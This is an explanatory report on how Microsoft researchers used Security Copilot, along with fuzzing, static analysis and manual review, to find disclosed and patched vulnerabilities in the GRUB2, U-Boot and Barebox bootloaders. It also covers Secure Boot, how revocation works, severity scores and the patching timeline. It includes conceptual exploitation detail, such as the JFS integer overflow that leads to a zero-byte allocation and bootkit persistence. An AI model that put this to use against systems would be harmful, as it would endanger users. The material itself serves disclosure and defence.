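# Microsoft's use of Security Copilot to find about 20 bootloader vulnerabilities

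## What did Microsoft report, and what is a bootloader?

On 31 March 2025 Microsoft published *Analyzing open-source bootloaders*, a post signed by Jonathan Bar Or of its Defender research team. It describes 20 security flaws that Microsoft researchers found in three open-source bootloaders with the help of an AI product, Microsoft Security Copilot. A bootloader runs before the operating system, loads it into memory and hands control to it. Eleven of the flaws were in GRUB2, four in U-Boot and five in Barebox. GRUB2 is the usual bootloader on Linux PCs and servers, and the other two are common on embedded devices. Each flaw has its own CVE, a public identifier for a reported vulnerability.

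Bar Or mainly credited Security Copilot with speed, saying it had saved the team roughly a week of manual review. The team found the 20 or so flaws by combining the AI with static analysis, which searches code for faults without running it; fuzzing, which runs code on masses of malformed input to see what breaks; and reading the code themselves.

The vulnerabilities were public before Microsoft's post, because the maintainers of the three bootloaders had released fixes on 18 and 19 February. On 18 February, Jan Setje-Eilers (2025) forwarded the GRUB2 maintainers' announcement to a public security mailing list in *GRUB CVE disclosures*. The announcement opens with three flaws that are not among Microsoft's 20: a bad memory write in the JPEG reader, a missing check for a failed memory allocation, and an integer overflow in the translation code. Evidently, others were also finding flaws in GRUB2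 that winter.

### From the power button to Linux

When someone switches on a computer, the first code to run is the firmware, which the manufacturer stores on the machine. On modern PCs and servers, the firmware follows a standard called UEFI. The US National Security Agency (NSA) divides the start-up into six phases in its *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). During the first four, the firmware initialises the hardware and picks a disk partition to boot from. The bootloader runs in the fifth phase and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the sixth.

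Whoever controls an early stage of booting controls every stage after it, so Secure Boot is designed to keep untrusted software out of the early stages. Before the firmware runs a piece of boot software, it checks that software against two lists. The db list holds the certificates and hashes (digital fingerprints) of trusted software, and the dbx list holds those of revoked software. The firmware blocks any program that matches dbx and runs any other program only if it matches db.

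Most PCs come with Microsoft's certificates already in db, so Linux needs Microsoft's signature to start on them. Microsoft does not sign each distributor's GRUB2 directly. Eclypsium's *There's a Hole in the Boot* (2020), a paper from a firmware-security company, puts this down to incompatible software licences. Each Linux distributor instead builds a small program called a shim, and Microsoft signs that. The chain on a Linux machine then runs as follows:

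1. The firmware checks Microsoft's signature on the shim and runs the shim.
2. The shim checks GRUB2 against the distributor's own certificate, which it carries inside it, and runs GRUB2.
3. GRUB2 checks the kernel and runs it.

A signature shows where a program came from but not whether it has bugs, so a vulnerable GRUB2 still passes the check. The target machine doesn't need to have a vulnerable copy already, because malware can replace its current bootloader with an older signed one that has a known vulnerability. After an earlier GRUB2 flaw, Oliver (2020) warned in a note for the CERT Coordination Center that the old shim and GRUB2 would stay useful to attackers until each machine's dbx listed them. A bug in a Linux bootloader can also affect people who have never used Linux, because a Windows PC will run the vulnerable GRUB2 if its firmware trusts Microsoft's certificate for third parties.

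Fixing a bootloader therefore requires releasing a new version and revoking the old ones, and revoking them is harder. Revocation through dbx has mostly worked by hash, and a hash identifies one exact build. Many distributors build GRUB2 in many versions, so revoking them all takes many hashes. The shim project's design document, Debian's *SBAT.md*, reports that one such event in 2020 required 150 hashes and 3 certificates, which took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that a typical machine reserves for the list.

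The shim developers created SBAT to solve this problem. Every build of GRUB2 includes a generation number in its signed metadata, and the machine stores the lowest number that the shim may accept. After a serious flaw, the maintainers raise GRUB2's number, say from 3 to 4. Changing the stored minimum to 4 then blocks every older build from every distributor at once, and takes no extra space. Because the shim performs this check, a flaw in the shim's own early code can still require a dbx entry.

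Revocation can also go wrong. In February 2020 Microsoft revoked a vulnerable GRUB2 that shipped on a Kaspersky rescue disk. According to Eclypsium, the update made some devices unusable, and Microsoft withdrew it.

### What an attacker gains by running first

A bootkit is malware that runs during the boot process. It can alter the operating system as it loads, so security software that starts later has to rely on a kernel the attacker has already changed. In its post, Microsoft warns of malware that survives reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the hard drive. Surviving a drive replacement would take an extra step, since GRUB2 is normally stored on the drive being replaced.

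Bootkits of this kind exist outside the laboratory. BlackLotus exploited flaws in Windows's own bootloader to disable Secure Boot enforcement from the bootloader stage onwards. The NSA describes how the infected machine still reported Secure Boot as active and enforcing.

Bootloaders are also unusually soft targets. GRUB2's developers wrote it in C, a language that leaves it to the programmer to make sure that data fits into the memory set aside for it. If a check is missing, the program may write past the end of that memory and over whatever lies beyond. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses the data can sometimes use it to run code of their own. Modern operating systems have several defences that make this harder. Bar Or lists four that a bootloader goes without:

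- No-execute memory (NX) stops the processor from running stored data as if it were code.
- Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves programs around in memory, so that an attacker cannot predict where useful code will be.
- Hardened allocators make it difficult to corrupt the program's records of which memory is in use.
- Stack canaries are random values that sit beside a function's return address and reveal an overflow when they change.

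GRUB2 has many features for a bootloader. It has to read the kernel from disk before the operating system's own drivers are available, so it contains its own code for FAT, NTFS, EXT, JFS, HFS, ReiserFS and other file systems. It also displays PNG, TGA and JPEG images, loads fonts, fetches files over HTTP and FTP, and offers a command line. Most of these features need a parser, which is code that takes in outside data and works out its structure, and an attacker may supply that data. Bar Or mentions Google's "Rule of 2", which forbids combining all three of untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege, as GRUB2 does. Earlier researchers had found memory flaws in GRUB2's image readers in 2021, its network code in 2022 and its NTFS code in 2023.

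### BootHole

The best-known precedent is BootHole, which Mickey Shkatov and Jesse Michael of Eclypsium disclosed in July 2020. GRUB2 reads its settings from a text file, grub.cfg, which is typically unsigned. The code that parses this file came partly from a standard tool called flex. When that code encountered a word too long for its buffer, it called an error routine that was supposed to halt the program. GRUB2's version of the routine only printed a message and returned, so the parser copied the overlong word into the buffer anyway.

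The overflow let an attacker write anywhere in memory and so take over the boot process, while every signature on the machine remained valid. The attacker needed administrator rights to edit the file, but the attack gave them lasting control beneath the operating system, which Secure Boot is supposed to deny even to an administrator. Almost every signed copy of GRUB2 was vulnerable. Oracle's *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, aka the GRUB2 BootHole*, written from the maintainers' side, describes a response involving around 100 people from 18 companies.

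To avoid going through that again six months later, security teams at Oracle, Red Hat, Canonical, VMware and Debian reviewed GRUB2 by hand and with static analysis, and fixed dozens of further problems. Canonical's team also found several flaws that received their own CVEs. Two were integer overflows in the code that reads symbolic links, one in the Squash file system and one in ext2. In 2025, Microsoft's researchers reported the same kind of mistake in neighbouring files. So at least some of what they found was a known type of error that a large review by motivated experts had missed.

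### The 20 flaws

An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for its variable and wraps round to a small number. Bar Or's worked example comes from GRUB2's code for JFS, a file system that IBM developed. A symbolic link is a file that contains only the path of another file. To follow one, GRUB2 reads the length of the path from the disk, sets aside that many bytes plus one, and copies the path in.

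The length is a 64-bit number, and an attacker who prepares the disk can set it to any value, including the largest, 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding one gives 2⁶⁴, which does not fit in 64 bits and becomes 0. GRUB2 then sets aside a buffer of zero bytes and copies the attacker's text into it. The copy ends far short of 2⁶⁴ bytes, but because the buffer has no space, all the copied text overwrites other data.

GRUB2's maintainers had already written functions, grub_add and grub_mul, that catch this kind of error, but plenty of older code did not call them. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-0677* entry describes the same sequence in the UFS code, where an unchecked size leads to a buffer that is too small and then a write past its end.

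| CVE | Bootloader | Location | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-0677 | GRUB2 | UFS | Integer overflow, symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-0678 | GRUB2 | Squash4 | Integer overflow, file reads |
| CVE-2025-0684 | GRUB2 | ReiserFS | Integer overflow, symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-0685 | GRUB2 | JFS | Integer overflow, symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-0686 | GRUB2 | RomFS | Integer overflow, symbolic links |
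| CVE-2025-0689 | GRUB2 | UDF | Out-of-bounds access, block reads |
| CVE-2024-56737 | GRUB2 | HFS | Unsafe string copy on mounting |
| CVE-2025-1125 | GRUB2 | HFS compression | Integer overflow, file opening |
| CVE-2025-0690 | GRUB2 | "read" command | Integer overflow, out-of-bounds write |
| CVE-2025-1118 | GRUB2 | "dump" command | Reads any memory address |
| CVE-2024-56738 | GRUB2 | Cryptographic comparison | Timing leak |
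| CVE-2025-26726 | U-Boot | SquashFS | Buffer overflow, directory table |
| CVE-2025-26727 | U-Boot | SquashFS | Buffer overflow, inodes (file records) |
| CVE-2025-26728 | U-Boot | SquashFS | Buffer overflow, nested file reads |
| CVE-2025-26729 | U-Boot | EroFS | Buffer overflow, symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-26721 | Barebox | Persistent storage | Buffer overflow, file creation |
| CVE-2025-26722 | Barebox | SquashFS | Buffer overflow, symbolic links |
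| CVE-2025-26723 | Barebox | EXT4 | Buffer overflow, symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-26724 | Barebox | CramFS | Buffer overflow, symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-26725 | Barebox | JFFS2 | Buffer overflow, directory entries |

Seventeen of the 20 vulnerabilities are in code that handles file systems or storage. Of the eight in GRUB2's file-system code, six are integer overflows that occur when the code calculates how much memory to set aside. Eight of the 20, spread across all three bootloaders, concern symbolic links. The 20 vulnerabilities therefore come from far fewer than 20 distinct mistakes, repeated in different places. Bar Or suspected that developers had copied file-system code, along with its mistakes, from one open-source project to another.

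The other three are all in GRUB2. Its "read" command takes a line from the keyboard and can overrun its buffer. Its "dump" command displays the contents of memory; GRUB2's developers had disabled similar commands in production versions but left this one enabled. The last flaw, which doesn't corrupt memory, is in a function that compares cryptographic values. The function's running time depends on the values it compares, so an attacker who can measure that time may learn something about a secret value.

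### Security Copilot in March 2025

Microsoft introduced Security Copilot in *The odds are against today's defenders* (2023) as an assistant for security staff. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's own security-specific model, and Microsoft acknowledged that it would make mistakes. SC Media's trade-press article on the findings, *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot*, instead called the product an "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery platform", which does not match Microsoft's own description. General sales began on 1 April 2024, the date Microsoft had announced. Customers could use Security Copilot through its own portal or inside Microsoft's other security products, and paid according to use.

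Security Copilot is intended for users such as security-operations analysts, IT administrators and chief information security officers. A user types a question in ordinary language. The system adds context from plugins, which draw on the customer's security products and on threat intelligence, and sends the expanded prompt to the language model. It then processes the answer with the plugins again before showing it. Microsoft's documentation lists uses such as investigating incidents, writing database queries and explaining malicious scripts, but it does not list searching source code for unknown flaws.

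Bar Or's team used Security Copilot, a general assistant for security offices, for a specialist's job. A week before the bootloader post, Microsoft (2025) announced eleven new Security Copilot agents, for preview in April, to handle jobs such as sorting phishing alerts and reviewing access policies. The agent closest to Bar Or's work prioritised known vulnerabilities and helped to install Windows patches.

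Bar Or did not name the version of the model underlying Security Copilot. According to the product's release notes, Microsoft added support for GPT-4.1 only in July 2025, months after the bootloader fixes, so the researchers must have used an earlier model, most likely another from the GPT-4 family. Microsoft's *Responsible AI FAQ* warns that the system may fail on prompts of hundreds of thousands of characters. GRUB2's source code is much longer than that, so the team would have had to choose which parts to show the model.

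## What did Security Copilot do, and what did people and other tools do?

Bar Or's team first asked Security Copilot which parts of a bootloader are most likely to have vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft, the tool listed network code, file systems and cryptographic signatures. The team chose file systems because it was already studying GRUB2's network code and knew that the firmware handles most of the cryptography. The list probably taught these researchers little, since earlier flaws in GRUB2's network and file-system code were already public.

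Next, the researchers had Copilot review the code for a single file system. They asked it to list every potential security issue and analyze whether an attacker could exploit each, then to identify the five most pressing. They checked those five by hand and found that three were false positives and a fourth was not exploitable. The fifth was an integer overflow, which they investigated further and found to be exploitable.

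One useful result in five is a tolerable rate for a file of this size. GRUB2's JFS code, for example, is about a thousand lines long, and checking five specific claims about it takes less time than reading all of it as carefully. But the rate comes from one file, after Copilot had already narrowed down a longer list, so it is weak evidence of how Copilot would do on the rest of GRUB2. Microsoft also didn't report how many real flaws in that file Copilot missed.

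The team then did variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to a known one. Copilot searched other GRUB2 files for the same kind of overflow. The researchers assumed it would miss some cases, so they also reviewed GRUB2 themselves and confirmed several more vulnerabilities.

The team also used ordinary tools. One was CodeQL, a static-analysis tool that turns source code into a database. An analyst can query it to find, for example, every place where a number read from disk determines the size of a buffer. Another was AFL++, a fuzzer that keeps altering its test inputs and builds on the ones that reach new parts of the program. The team ran it on grub-emu, a version of GRUB2 that runs as a normal program on top of an operating system, so a crash doesn't take down the machine.

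### The JFS flaw in numbers

Microsoft's worked example, the JFS symbolic-link flaw, comes down to one line of code:

```
symlink = grub_malloc (size + 1);
```

The extra byte is for the zero that marks the end of a piece of text in C. Suppose that a link points to /boot/vmlinuz, which is 13 characters long. If an attacker replaces the 13 on the disk with the largest 64-bit number, written 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF in hexadecimal, the sum wraps round to 0:

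| | Normal link | Malicious link |
|---|---|---|
| Size read from disk | 13 | 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF |
| Size + 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Memory set aside | 14 bytes | 0 bytes |
| Length GRUB2 then tries to copy | 13 bytes | 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF bytes |

In Google's copy of the source code, GRUB2 checks whether the allocation failed, but this doesn't catch the error because a request for zero bytes succeeds. GRUB2 then passes the original size, without the added 1, to the function that reads the path from the disk.

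If the read returns without an error, GRUB2 writes the closing zero at position "size" in the buffer. When all 64 bits of "size" are set, it can also represent −1, so the zero lands one byte before the buffer starts. Linux's own JFS driver had a similar bug. Li reported in *jfs* (2026) that a negative link size makes the driver write a single zero byte just before the intended memory.

The standard repair replaces the plain addition with GRUB2's checked version:

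```
if (grub_add (size, 1, &sz))
    (report an error and stop)
symlink = grub_malloc (sz);
```

The function grub_add puts the sum in sz and returns true if the sum does not fit, so the malicious link produces an error message instead of an empty buffer. Lidong Chen of Oracle made this change to the symbolic-link code for two other file systems, F2FS and XFS, according to Debian's copy of the February 2025 patches. For JFS itself, the maintainers blocked the attack by preventing the file system from loading when Secure Boot is on.

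People had already recognised the pattern without AI. In July 2020 Jones, a Red Hat developer, made the same repair in GRUB2's code for HFS+, an Apple file system. Jones explained in *hfsplus* that the sizes come from a file system that a user may have supplied, so GRUB2 can't safely use them in arithmetic without checking them. But the neighbouring file, which handles HFS+ compression, still contained an unchecked multiplication when Bar Or reported it more than four years later.

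Before Chen's patch, GRUB2 took a 64-bit size from an F2FS disk and added 1 without a check, exactly as it did with JFS. This flaw is not among Microsoft's 20. Copilot and the researchers may have missed it, or they may have seen it and judged it harmless. Chen didn't say in the patch whether an attacker could have exploited it, and the maintainers gave CVEs only to flaws they considered potentially exploitable.

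### JFS or JFFS2?

Microsoft says the first code Copilot reviewed was for JFFS2, a file system for the flash memory in embedded devices. JFFS2 is unrelated to JFS, a similarly named file system that runs on ordinary disks.

*GRUB features*, a chapter of GNU's official manual, lists JFS but not JFFS2 among the file systems that GRUB2 can read, and so does an older edition of the manual. Microsoft then describes a search of "other GRUB2 files", which implies that the first file also belonged to GRUB2. Microsoft most likely wrote JFFS2 by mistake and meant JFS. If so, the one exploitable flaw in Copilot's top five may well be the JFS overflow above.

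That is a guess, because Microsoft never says which flaw came out of the review. One of the five flaws Microsoft found in Barebox is in its JFFS2 code, so the writer may instead have mixed up two stages of the work. Either way, an outsider trying to repeat the experiment could not be sure which file to start with.

### From GRUB2 to U-Boot and Barebox

After the GRUB2 flaws were confirmed, the researchers tested their suspicion that other bootloaders had copied the same code. They asked Copilot to find code on GitHub that resembled GRUB2's file-system code. The first results were mostly forks of GRUB2, which are modified copies of the whole project. The team refined the search and went through the results by hand, which led them to U-Boot and Barebox. Microsoft says "further investigation" then found nine flaws in the two projects, but it doesn't describe that investigation or say whether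 it involved Copilot.

The flaw most similar to the JFS one is in U-Boot's code for EROFS, a read-only file system. In *Security vulnerabilities report to Das-U-Boot*, Bar Or (2025) explained to the maintainers that a link size of 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF leads to a request for zero bytes, as in the JFS flaw, and recommended checked arithmetic here too.

Bar Or wrote in the same report that many additions and multiplications in U-Boot looked unsafe, but not all of them were exploitable. This suggests that most of the labour went into checking the suspicious code. Finding every line that matches a pattern is quick, but somebody then has to work out, for each match, whether an attacker controls the number and what lies in memory beyond the buffer.

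Microsoft says that U-Boot and Barebox share code with GRUB2, but it doesn't print matching passages. The shared mistakes could also have arisen independently. Text in C always needs room for a closing zero, so two programmers who have never seen each other's work will both write "length plus one", and both may forget to check it. Barebox did evidently copy some code from Linux, though, without keeping up with the fixes. Weinberger (2025), in *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Barebox*, attributes several flaws in its SquashFS code to missing Linux patches.

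### Did AI find 20 flaws?

Microsoft does not say which of the team's methods found which flaw. Its account of the prompts allows a rough sorting, if the first file was indeed JFS:

| Flaws | Number | Copilot's part, as Microsoft describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in the first file | 1 | Listed it among five issues, which people then checked |
| Similar overflows in GRUB2's other file-system code | 5 | Searched for the pattern, alongside a manual review |
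| U-Boot and Barebox | 9 | Helped to single out the two projects |
| Remaining GRUB2 flaws | 5 | None described |

Copilot clearly found one of the 20 flaws and plausibly found another five. For the nine in U-Boot and Barebox, it may only have shown the researchers where to look.

The last five vulnerabilities are varied. One is an integer overflow in the command that reads from the keyboard, and the search for similar patterns could have found it. The timing leak was almost certainly found another way. It is in GRUB2's cryptographic code, which the team had decided not to focus on, and Microsoft says it closely resembles a flaw the company had earlier disclosed in Netgear routers. A researcher who remembered that flaw would have known what to look for.

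Saying that "AI found 20 flaws" overstates what Microsoft reported, but Copilot's contribution was not trivial. Working from a plain request, the general-purpose assistant identified a real memory-corruption flaw in code that experts had already reviewed after BootHole.

### Other people were finding the same flaws

GRUB2's maintainers named the finders when they published their fixes. Kiper (2025), in *GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, listed 21 CVEs:

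| Credited to | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Jonathan Bar Or | 8 |
| Nils Langius | 7 |
| B Horn | 5 |
| Bar Or and Horn jointly | 1 |

The joint credit is for the flaw in the "dump" command. Three of the flaws credited to Langius are in the code for translation files and tar archives, and are the same kind of mistake as the JFS flaw. Horn also wrote 31 of the 73 patches in the release, and Chen wrote 23. Bar Or wrote one, for the keyboard command.

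Kiper's list includes ten of Microsoft's eleven GRUB2 flaws, all but the timing leak. One of the ten, the flaw in mounting an HFS disk, is listed as CVE-2024-45782 instead of CVE-2024-56737, with Horn as its finder.

CVE-2024-45782 and CVE-2024-56737 are the same flaw, though their descriptions don't make this obvious. Debian's *CVE-2024-45782* entry describes GRUB2 copying a disk's volume name without checking its length, while Debian's *CVE-2024-56737* entry mentions only an overflow through crafted "sblock" data. Horn's patch, *fs/hfs* (2024), changed only the line that copies the volume name out of the sblock structure, and it lists both CVEs as fixed.

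Horn's patch is dated 12 May 2024. OSV's *CVE-2024-56737* (2024), an entry in an open vulnerability database, shows that the CVE number Microsoft lists for the flaw became public more than seven months later, on 29 December 2024. The maintainers didn't publish Horn's patch until February 2025, so Bar Or's team could easily have found the flaw independently.

Elsewhere, the two researchers reported different flaws in how GRUB2 follows symbolic links on UFS, another old file system. Horn reported an unsafe text copy, which AlmaLinux's *Add Several CVE fixes* also dates to 12 May 2024, and Bar Or reported an unchecked size calculation.

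Maintainers had their own doubts about this code. Axtens (2021), in *fs/hfs*, had stopped GRUB2 from loading HFS under Secure Boot because its problems were too complex to fix in such an old format. A later Axtens patch, dated 23 March 2024, did the same for JFS, UFS and nine other file systems. Its description cites CVE numbers from 2025 and credits Bar Or with five of the flaws, so somebody must have edited it afterwards, but Axtens may still have decided to shut these file systems out before Bar Or reported anything. Ordinary fuzzing also exposed a separate memory error in the JFS code, which Chen (2024) fixed in *fs/jfs* in November 2024.

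Two researchers at the Austrian firm sigma star, Richard Weinberger and David Gstir, had already found the same type of flaw in U-Boot and Barebox. *Multiple Vulnerabilities in U-Boot* (Weinberger, 2025) listed six flaws on 17 February 2025, and the Barebox advisory of the same day listed three. The January 2025 versions of the two bootloaders included fixes for all nine, before Bar Or first wrote to U-Boot's maintainers on 6 February.

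One of the sigma star flaws is nearly the same as the JFS example, but with a 32-bit size. According to Debian's entry for *CVE-2024-57256*, U-Boot reads a link size of 0xffffffff from an ext4 disk and adds 1, which wraps the size to zero, so it requests zero bytes. Microsoft later reported a symbolic-link overflow in Barebox's ext4 code. Weinberger and Gstir had also found overflows in how both U-Boot and Barebox follow SquashFS links, so they too had been tracing the same mistake across projects.

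How far the two sets of findings overlap is harder to establish. The EROFS flaw in U-Boot is not on sigma star's list. Nor are Microsoft's Barebox flaws in CramFS, JFFS2, ext4 and persistent storage. Two pairs look alike:

- In Barebox, both teams reported an overflow in following SquashFS symbolic links.
- In U-Boot, sigma star reported memory corruption when listing a SquashFS directory, and Microsoft an overflow in reading the SquashFS directory table.

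They could be duplicates if Bar Or was reading older versions of the code. They could also be separate mistakes in the same functions, or cases the first fix didn't cover. The short public descriptions fit all three explanations.

Weinberger mentions no AI in either advisory, and Kiper mentions none for Horn or Langius. That is only weak evidence that they used none, because Kiper doesn't mention AI for Bar Or either, and Bar Or didn't mention Copilot when reporting to U-Boot. The credits do show that several people were finding this kind of flaw at about the same time, and that Horn and the sigma star team were ahead of Microsoft on some of them. If Copilot gave Bar Or's team an advantage, it was probably speed.

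### A week saved, compared with what?

Microsoft says Copilot sped up the work and estimates that it saved a week, but gives no measurements to support the estimate. It doesn't say how long the project took or how many people worked on it, so a week could be half of the total or a small fraction. It also doesn't say whether it subtracted the time spent on false positives. Microsoft didn't publish its prompts or Copilot's full answers, and no second team did the same job without Copilot.

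A fair test would give two groups of equally experienced researchers the version of GRUB2 from just before the February 2025 fixes. Both groups would have CodeQL, AFL++ and the same number of hours, but only one would have Security Copilot. The organisers would fix the model version and record every prompt. Judges would decide whether each reported flaw was real and exploitable without knowing which group had reported it. The test would need several runs because language models can answer the same question differently each time. The 73 patches would provide a partial list of known flaws, so the organisers could count misses as well as finds. They would need different code for any model trained after February 2025, because the fixes might be in its training data.

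A third group using only a text search would be worth adding. The faulty lines in JFS and in U-Boot's EROFS code both request memory for some length "+ 1", and any code editor can list every such line in seconds. That search would miss the flaws in Squash4 and HFS+ compression, where the unchecked step was a multiplication (Chen 2025, *fs*). A second search for multiplications would catch those but also return more harmless matches to read through. How much of the week Copilot saved depends on how long an expert would take to sort through those lists unaided.

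## How serious were the flaws, and how were they fixed?

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Using AI to Uncover Critical Bootloader Vulnerabilities* called all 20 flaws critical. In CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score, "critical" means 9.0 or more. GRUB2's maintainers scored the nine flaws they credited to Bar Or between 4.4 and 6.4, all in the medium range. The highest score in their release was 7.5, for a network-booting flaw that Horn reported.

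All nine scores assume an attacker who already has high privileges, such as an administrator's. The ratings in Kiper's announcement break down as follows:

| GRUB2 flaw | Score | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven file-system flaws | 6.4 each | High privileges, a specially prepared file system and favourable conditions |
| "read" command | 6.1 | High privileges, physical access and someone at the keyboard |
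| "dump" command | 4.4 | High privileges; the attacker can read memory but not change it |

The "read" flaw is close to harmless in practice. According to the title of Bar Or's own patch, triggering it takes more than 2³¹ characters of input. A person typing ten characters a second would need almost seven years, and a device that imitates a keyboard and sends a thousand characters a second would need 25 days.

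Scores for the same flaw can differ widely. The maintainers scored the flaw in mounting an HFS disk 6.7, Red Hat scored it 7.8, and its score in the public CVE database is 8.8. The maintainers assumed an attacker who has administrator rights and needs no help from anyone else. Red Hat assumed an attacker with no rights who tricks a user into running GRUB2 on a malicious disk image. The CVE database's score is based on the same trick but with the attack classed as coming over a network, which is hard to justify for code that reads a disk during booting.

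### Why a Secure Boot bypass still matters

Secure Boot is meant to hold even against an administrator, so a flaw that requires administrator rights is more serious here than in most software. Malware that gains those rights through an ordinary infection could copy a vulnerable GRUB2 and a malicious file system onto the machine, restart it and take over, without the attacker ever touching the computer. Slashdot's *Microsoft Uses AI To Find Flaws In GRUB2, U-Boot, Barebox Bootloaders* quotes the news site BleepingComputer as saying that exploiting the flaws would probably require local access, but that BlackLotus got such access through malware.

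The maintainers' scores also depend on a CVSS setting called scope, which records whether an attack can do harm beyond the vulnerable program's security boundary. They marked it "unchanged" for all nine flaws. But GRUB2 loads the operating system, so an attacker who controls GRUB2 can control the operating system too. "Changed" would be at least as defensible, and the maintainers chose it for Horn's network flaw. Changing that setting raises the seven file-system flaws from 6.4 to 7.5, which CVSS counts as high.

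Microsoft also warned that attackers might be able to bypass BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. It said its researchers had confirmed that the GRUB2 file-system flaws were exploitable, but it published no working exploit. In their notices, the maintainers and distributors did not mention any real attacks that used the flaws.

### Flaws in code that many machines don't use

A flaw in a file-system module can only help an attacker if the signed copy of GRUB2 can load that module. Red Hat doesn't build the HFS module for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, 8 or 9, so the HFS mounting flaw doesn't affect them. Red Hat's February fixes, as AlmaLinux republished them, name only three of Bar Or's nine CVEs: the ones for UFS, "read" and "dump". Red Hat may leave out most of the other modules too. But the list doesn't reliably show which modules Red Hat builds, because it also names the HFS mounting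 flaw.

Barebox's maintainer said that nobody should rely on its file systems for security. In *Filesystem memory corruption fixes*, a message introducing the patches, Hauer (2025) advised manufacturers to use signed FIT images on a raw partition instead. A FIT image bundles the kernel with the other files it needs to start. If Barebox reads the image straight from a raw partition, it can check the signature without parsing a file system that an attacker may have altered.

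Hauer admitted that the project had never made this advice explicit until a colleague did so that same month. A manufacturer could therefore have built a secure boot chain on a Barebox file system in good faith, and the flaws are serious on such a product. They matter much less on other devices, because a device that follows Hauer's advice never exposes the faulty code, and if a device checks no signatures, an attacker who can alter the file system can already replace the kernel. Microsoft thought attackers would most likely need physical access to exploit the Barebox and U-Boot flaws.

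Even with the fixes, Hauer didn't consider the file systems suitable for secure boot. The project was considering dm-verity, a Linux mechanism that checks each block of a disk against a trusted hash, so tampered blocks would never reach the file-system code.

### How the three projects handled the reports

Bar Or wrote to U-Boot's maintainers on 6 February 2025 to ask how to report four security flaws and whether to encrypt the report. Tom Rini, who maintains U-Boot, replied the next day that the project's policy was to post such reports on its public mailing list. Bar Or sent the details within hours.

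The maintainer of U-Boot's EROFS code called the overflow there "a corner case" and promised to deal with it later. On 11 February, Rini told Bar Or that the reports "seem valid" and that U-Boot had no authority to issue CVE numbers, so Bar Or obtained them from MITRE, which runs the CVE programme. On 25 February, 19 days after the first message, Rini confirmed to Bar Or that U-Boot had merged every patch Rini knew of.

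GRUB2's maintainers kept their fixes under embargo until 18 February, when they published all 73 patches. But Bar Or's report on the U-Boot mailing list had already described the EROFS overflow in full, and GRUB2 had the same mistake in several files. For about eleven days before the patches came out, anyone who read the report could have gone looking for the mistake in GRUB2. On 11 February, Bar Or also told the mailing list that other bootloaders, including Barebox, had similar problems. Three days later, Bar Or mistakenly sent the details of the Barebox flaws to the U-Boot thread, before Barebox had posted any fixes.

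Microsoft's dates mostly agree with the mailing lists, but it used "released updates" loosely:

| Bootloader | Update released, according to Microsoft | What happened on the mailing list |
|---|---|---|
| GRUB2 | 18 February | Maintainers published 73 patches on 18 February |
| U-Boot | 19 February | Rini confirmed on 25 February that all known patches were in |
| Barebox | 19 February | Hauer posted five patches on 19 February and applied them on 21 February |

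Microsoft gave the date Hauer proposed the Barebox patches. After Hauer applied them, device manufacturers still had to build new firmware from the corrected code and deliver it to customers.

### Blocking whole file systems

Besides correcting the faulty lines, GRUB2's maintainers used the February patches to remove many file systems from the list that GRUB2 can load when Secure Boot is on. Under Secure Boot, GRUB2 runs in a restricted state called lockdown, in which it refuses some commands and modules. GRUB's *Lockdown when booting on a secure setup* explains that GRUB2 then loads only the file systems that its developers think are more robust and widely used.

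The maintainers fixed five of Bar Or's flaws, in JFS, UFS, ReiserFS, RomFS and UDF, by stopping GRUB2 from loading those file systems when Secure Boot is on. GRUB2 can still load them when Secure Boot is off, but an attacker doesn't need an overflow then, because GRUB2 will start an unsigned kernel anyway. Under lockdown, Horn's patches also blocked "dump" and "hexdump", two commands that display the contents of memory.

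Correcting an addition removes one flaw, while blocking the whole file system also stops attackers from using flaws that nobody has found yet. This is valuable in code where researchers keep finding more. The maintainers didn't need a full list of flaws to decide to block a file system. In *fs/bfs*, Axtens (2025) explained that another old file system was blocked because it was "not fuzz-clean", meaning that malformed input still exposed faults in it. Axtens had also blocked HFS in March 2021, partly because its code could call itself without end. In versions with that block, the mounting flaw that Horn and Microsoft later reported could not help an attacker under Secure Boot.

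Blocking file systems hurts people who boot from one of them and also want Secure Boot. Brockmeier (2026) reported for the Linux news site LWN that Julian Andres Klode, an Ubuntu developer, had proposed removing many more features from GRUB2 in Ubuntu 26.10 to improve its security. Many of those features had vocal defenders.

### The timing leak

The February release did not fix the timing leak in GRUB2's cryptographic comparison function. The function compared two values byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so it ran longer when more of the opening bytes were right. An attacker who could measure that time perfectly could work out a 16-byte secret one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸ without the leak.

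An attacker would have few chances to make the precise timing measurements needed to exploit CVE-2024-56738 in GRUB2. Red Hat rates the flaw as low severity because GRUB2 runs as a single thread during booting and many setups never use the affected code for secure web connections.

A GRUB2 maintainer had discussed replacing the function in December 2024, but the bug was still open when Microsoft published its post. The post told readers to keep their bootloaders up to date, though this flaw had no official update yet. Amin (*CVE-2024-56738*, 2025) offered Debian a version of the function that always goes through every byte. Debian's security team wanted GRUB2's own developers to accept a fix first, and they still had not done so on 2 May. They had accepted one by 25 July, when Lin (*Constant-time grub_crypto_memcmp()*, 2025) copied their new code into SUSE's package. In September, Burton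 (*grub2*, 2025) added the fix to a toolkit for building embedded Linux systems.

### How long distributors took

The other GRUB2 fixes reached users at very different speeds. openSUSE's package source had the February patches about seven hours after Kiper announced them. Debian fixed its development version early, but not the stable version that most of its users ran.

| Distribution | Fix available | Time since 18 February 2025 |
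|---|---|---|
| openSUSE (package source) | 19 February 2025 | Hours |
| AlmaLinux | 13 May 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Debian 12 | Spring 2026 | More than a year |
| Debian 10 (extended support) | 24 July 2026 | 17 months |

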